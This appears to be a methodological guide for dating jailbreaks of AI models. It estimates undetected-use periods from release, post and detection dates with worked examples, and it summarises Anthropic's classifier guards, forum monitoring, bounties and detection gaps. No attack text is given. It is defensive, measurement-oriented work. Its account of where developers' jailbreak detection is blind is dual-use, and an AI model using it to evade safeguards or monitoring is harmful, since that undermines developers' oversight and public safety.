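A model's safeguards can change while its name stays the same. Anthropic says in its February 2026 risk report that it has repeatedly altered its classifier guards, which screen Claude's messages for dangerous content, to make them stronger and cheaper. If a jailbreak became possible only after such a change, R is the date of the change, which outsiders will rarely know. The model's release date is a safe substitute because it can only make the maximum too long. The investigator should also note any time the model was out of service. Anthropic withdrew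 Claude Fable 5 in 2026 and later redeployed it, and nobody outside the company could have used a jailbreak on it in between.

One detection can have several dates. Anthropic gives approved bounty hunters a special version of the model and can monitor what they try on it, so the company could see a jailbreak succeed before the hunter reports it. A contractor that watches forums might find a post days before telling the developer. If the records support more than one date, the earliest plausible detection date gives a safe minimum for the period of undetected use, and the latest gives a safe maximum.

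Developers and posters may also disagree about whether a jailbreak worked. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Such disputes can arise because Fable 5's classifiers block some harmless cybersecurity requests as a precaution, so a prompt could get past them without producing anything Anthropic considers dangerous. The investigator should decide what counts as success before looking at the post.

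A screenshot of a forbidden answer may also come from a customer who was exempt from the safeguard. Anthropic exempts some vetted users from its classifier guards, including up to 10,000 at one life sciences company. If a second person got the jailbreak to work from an ordinary account, that would rule out this explanation.

### A worked example

In this invented case, set in a non-leap year, a developer releases a model on 10 January. The earliest post of a working jailbreak appears on an open forum on 2 May. The post includes a forbidden answer, which another user reproduces the same day. On 20 June, the developer's own classifier flags the jailbreak in a customer's conversation.

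minimum = D − P = 20 June − 2 May = 49 days

maximum = D − R = 20 June − 10 January = 161 days

The exploitation period was somewhere between 49 and 161 days, and nothing in the dates favours one part of that range over another. To show what different posting lags would imply, the investigator can add an assumed lag to the minimum, as long as the result doesn't go back past the release date:

estimate = the smaller of (D − P + assumed lag) and (D − R)

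For want of a measured posting lag, the example borrows the 23- and 142-day delays between platforms that Shen and colleagues found in 2023.

| Assumed posting lag | Implied first use | Minimum plus lag | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 2 May | 49 days | 49 days |
| 23 days | 9 April | 72 days | 72 days |
| 142 days | 11 December of the previous year | 191 days | 161 days |

The 142-day lag would put first use 30 days before the model's release, which is impossible. Counting from the release date instead reduces the estimate to 161 days. Any lag of 112 days or more gives the same estimate.

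A fair summary of the three estimates is that the jailbreak was in use for at least 49 days and at most 161, and for 72 if the posting lag was 23 days. The estimates aren't probabilities, and the middle one isn't the most likely. Their average, 94 days, depends entirely on which lags the investigator chose.

### Changing the facts

Suppose the earliest working post dates from 5 July, 15 days after detection. The minimum period of undetected use is then zero, and the maximum is still 161 days. A posting lag of 23 days gives 8 days of undetected use, and a lag of 142 days gives 127. The lag must be at least 15 days, because the customer whose conversation set off the classifier had already used the jailbreak by 20 June.

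A doubtful match affects the minimum but not the maximum. If the search also finds a similar post from 14 March, and readers can't agree whether it is the same jailbreak, the safe minimum is still 49 days, though it could be 98. If the March post does match, the three lags give estimates of 98, 121 and 161 days.

The range can be much narrower for a jailbreak carried over from an earlier model. Suppose somebody posted the text on 20 November, when the developer's previous model was in service, and a comment from 25 January convincingly shows it working on the new one. The minimum for the new model is then 146 days and the maximum is 161. The borrowed lags don't help here, because the text was already public on release day and the only unknown is how soon somebody tried it on the new model. The developer may also have known about the jailbreak from the old model, in which case D has to be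 the day it learned that the jailbreak worked on the new one. Otherwise, the detection date could fall before release.

Developers may also give only a vague detection date. If the developer in the original example says it noticed the jailbreak "in June", the safe minimum is 30 days, from 2 May to 1 June, and the safe maximum is 171 days, from 10 January to 30 June.

### When the developer reads the same forum

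In the worked example, the developer's classifier found the jailbreak independently of the forum. If an employee had instead found the 2 May post while reading the forum on 20 June, the minimum of 49 days would still be correct. But those 49 days would measure how long the developer took to find the post, and would be very weak evidence of how long people had used the jailbreak before posting it.

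Suppose a developer finds every forum post exactly seven days after it appears and has no other way of detecting jailbreaks. One user posts a jailbreak the day after first using it, and another keeps one private for 100 days before posting it. D − P is seven days for both, although the jailbreaks were in use for 8 and 107 days before detection. An assessor using D − P to compare developers would rate this developer highly, even though it can't detect a jailbreak that nobody posts.

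Adding an assumed lag doesn't solve the problem. If the reaction time is seven days and the assumed lag is 23 days, the estimate is 30 days, and more than three quarters of that is assumed.

The post date can also depend on detection, as when a finder waits for the developer to fix a jailbreak before posting it. The time between detection and the post then measures the delay in disclosure.

The surest way to find out whether a developer detected a jailbreak through a public post is to ask how it detected the jailbreak and, if a post was involved, which one. That post may be earlier than the one the investigator found. With enough cases, the dates are also evidence. If detection didn't depend on posts, the developer should notice some jailbreaks before anyone posts them. A developer that noticed 20 jailbreaks, each within a few days after the first post, was probably reading the posts.

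### What developers disclose about detection

Anthropic has outside companies monitor public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, especially universal ones, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with Claude Opus 4. By February 2026, these contractors were also searching the deep and dark web, which ordinary search engines don't reach, for universal jailbreaks relevant to chemical and biological weapons, markets in jailbreaks and leaked access keys. An investigator dating a jailbreak for Claude therefore can't assume that Anthropic detected it independently of the post.

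This monitoring had apparently found little. Anthropic said in February that it knew of no publicly known universal jailbreak for its upgraded classifier guards since introducing them in May 2025. Its contractors had found none in private spaces either, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether none existed there or the contractors had failed to get in. It had learned of jailbreaks from its bug bounty and outside red-teamers.

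Anthropic's definition of "publicly known" is narrower than the one used for P, because it covers only jailbreaks that people can readily find by searching the internet for terms like "jailbreak". A post on an open Discord server could count as the first public post without meeting Anthropic's definition, so Anthropic's statement doesn't prove that nobody had posted these jailbreaks.

Even a bounty report may depend on a public post. According to the 2025 document, the bounty encourages people to report publicly available jailbreaks as well as new ones. By February 2026 Anthropic was offering up to $45,000 for a novel universal jailbreak, which gives bounty hunters less reason to submit one they found on Reddit. They also have to sign a confidentiality agreement, so their own discoveries may become public late or not at all.

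The developer's conversation records are the best source of a detection date that doesn't depend on posts. In 2025 Anthropic planned to search them with slower, more accurate classifiers, partly to identify jailbreaks in use. By February 2026 it had made this a lower priority because the results hadn't been useful enough to act on. It later listed such monitoring among Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, so its usefulness may differ between models and kinds of misuse.

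None of this gives an investigator a usable D. The February report's discussion of universal jailbreaks includes no detection dates for individual cases, and Anthropic removed some details for public safety. According to the report, jailbreaks found through the bounty and red-teaming took longer to fix than Anthropic had hoped. In 2025 the company had aimed to strengthen its classifiers within days or weeks of a discovery.

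Anthropic's reports on criminal misuse give only broad dates. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Disruption comes after detection, so this nine-month window doesn't date detection even roughly. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and open sources as the ways the company finds such activity. An investigator needs to know which of these applied in the particular case.

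Anthropic's practice may differ from OpenAI's or Google's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, says AI developers as a group rely on their own red-teaming, bug bounties and tests by government institutes. Some may well monitor forums too, so an investigator has to ask each one.

### Why an average of public cases is misleading

An average exploitation period, even one calculated from dozens of dated jailbreaks, describes only jailbreaks that somebody posted and the developer detected. People choose which jailbreaks to post, and a jailbreak that the developer never detects has no D.

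A simple calculation shows how little the public cases settle. Suppose 40 of 100 jailbreaks become public, with an average exploitation period of 30 days. If the other 60 averaged 5 days, the overall average would be 15 days:

0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 5 = 15

If the other 60 averaged 200 days, it would be 132. The 40 public cases fit either figure equally well.

This is a practical problem for the best-protected models. Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreaks for its new classifiers, so an average based on public posts would have left out every one it did know about. Anthropic also says that British and American government testers found universal jailbreaks tailored to its defences, and that it used these findings to improve the defences. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the British institute was much better at finding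 new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

Public posts are more useful for models with weaker protection. Anthropic says that many highly effective universal jailbreaks are widely known and work on most of today's models, unless the developer has added classifiers like its own. Even for these models, the average still has to include jailbreaks that were posted only after detection, which count as zero days. If six jailbreaks each have a minimum of 30 days of undetected use and four count as zero, the average minimum is 18 days, whereas leaving out the four would raise it to 30.

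### Why a post date doesn't measure users or harm

It takes only one person to post a jailbreak. Piet and colleagues describe successful jailbreaks as spreading in stages, from discovery to large-scale adoption. The 49 days in the worked example could therefore include heavy use by thousands of people throughout, or only a few attempts by the inventor and then use by a single customer in June.

The developer's records can show how many people were involved. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters didn't run from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. Although this was a gap in the safeguards and not a jailbreak, it shows that internal records can include figures that a public archive couldn't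 have supplied.

Harm also depends on what the jailbreak lets people do. In mid-2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks. It adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of task it works on
- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack
- how easily attackers can get hold of it

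A public post directly affects only the last score. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest rating no matter how many people know about it. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before other tools could find the flaw, but today it would rate zero because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

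The length of the exploitation period matters for some kinds of misuse. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it would worry more about a jailbreak that lasted 161 days than one that lasted 49. It also acknowledges that a single session might be enough, in which case even a short period could be dangerous.

### What a report should state

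Other people can check an estimate only if they know how the investigator reached it. The last column of the table continues the invented example.

| Item | What to state | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version or safeguard, its release date and any time out of service | Released on 10 January, no interruptions |
| Detection | The date, who supplied it, how detection happened and whether the developer monitors the forum | 20 June, from the developer; its classifier flagged a conversation; it also monitors the forum |
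| Sources searched | Platforms, archives and search phrases, and places the investigator couldn't search | Reddit posts and comments in Arctic Shift, and three open Discord servers; no closed servers |
| Cut-off date | The last day that each source covers, and the day of the search | Both sources to 31 July; searched on 10 August |
| Matching rule | The similarity formula, the threshold and the reader's judgement, including rejected matches | Edit distance divided by the longer text, threshold 0.7; two readers agreed; no doubtful matches |
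| Post date | The timestamp used and whether anyone edited the post | Reddit creation time, 2 May; archived copy from 3 May shows no edit |
| Evidence that it worked | What the post shows, on which model, and who confirmed it | A forbidden answer from the new model; a second user reproduced it the same day |
| Lag assumptions | Each lag, where it comes from and any estimate that the release date cut | 0, 23 and 142 days; the last two are delays between platforms in 2023; 191 days cut to 161 |

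The cut-off date needs its own entry because it can be well before publication. For instance, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers events only up to 15 July. An archive may also add older posts later, so a repeat search could find an earlier copy that the first investigator could not have seen.

The report can leave out the jailbreak's text, which might still work on some models. The investigator can instead publish a hash of the detected text and give the text itself to assessors who need it. The assessors can then confirm that they have the exact version and repeat the comparison with each post.
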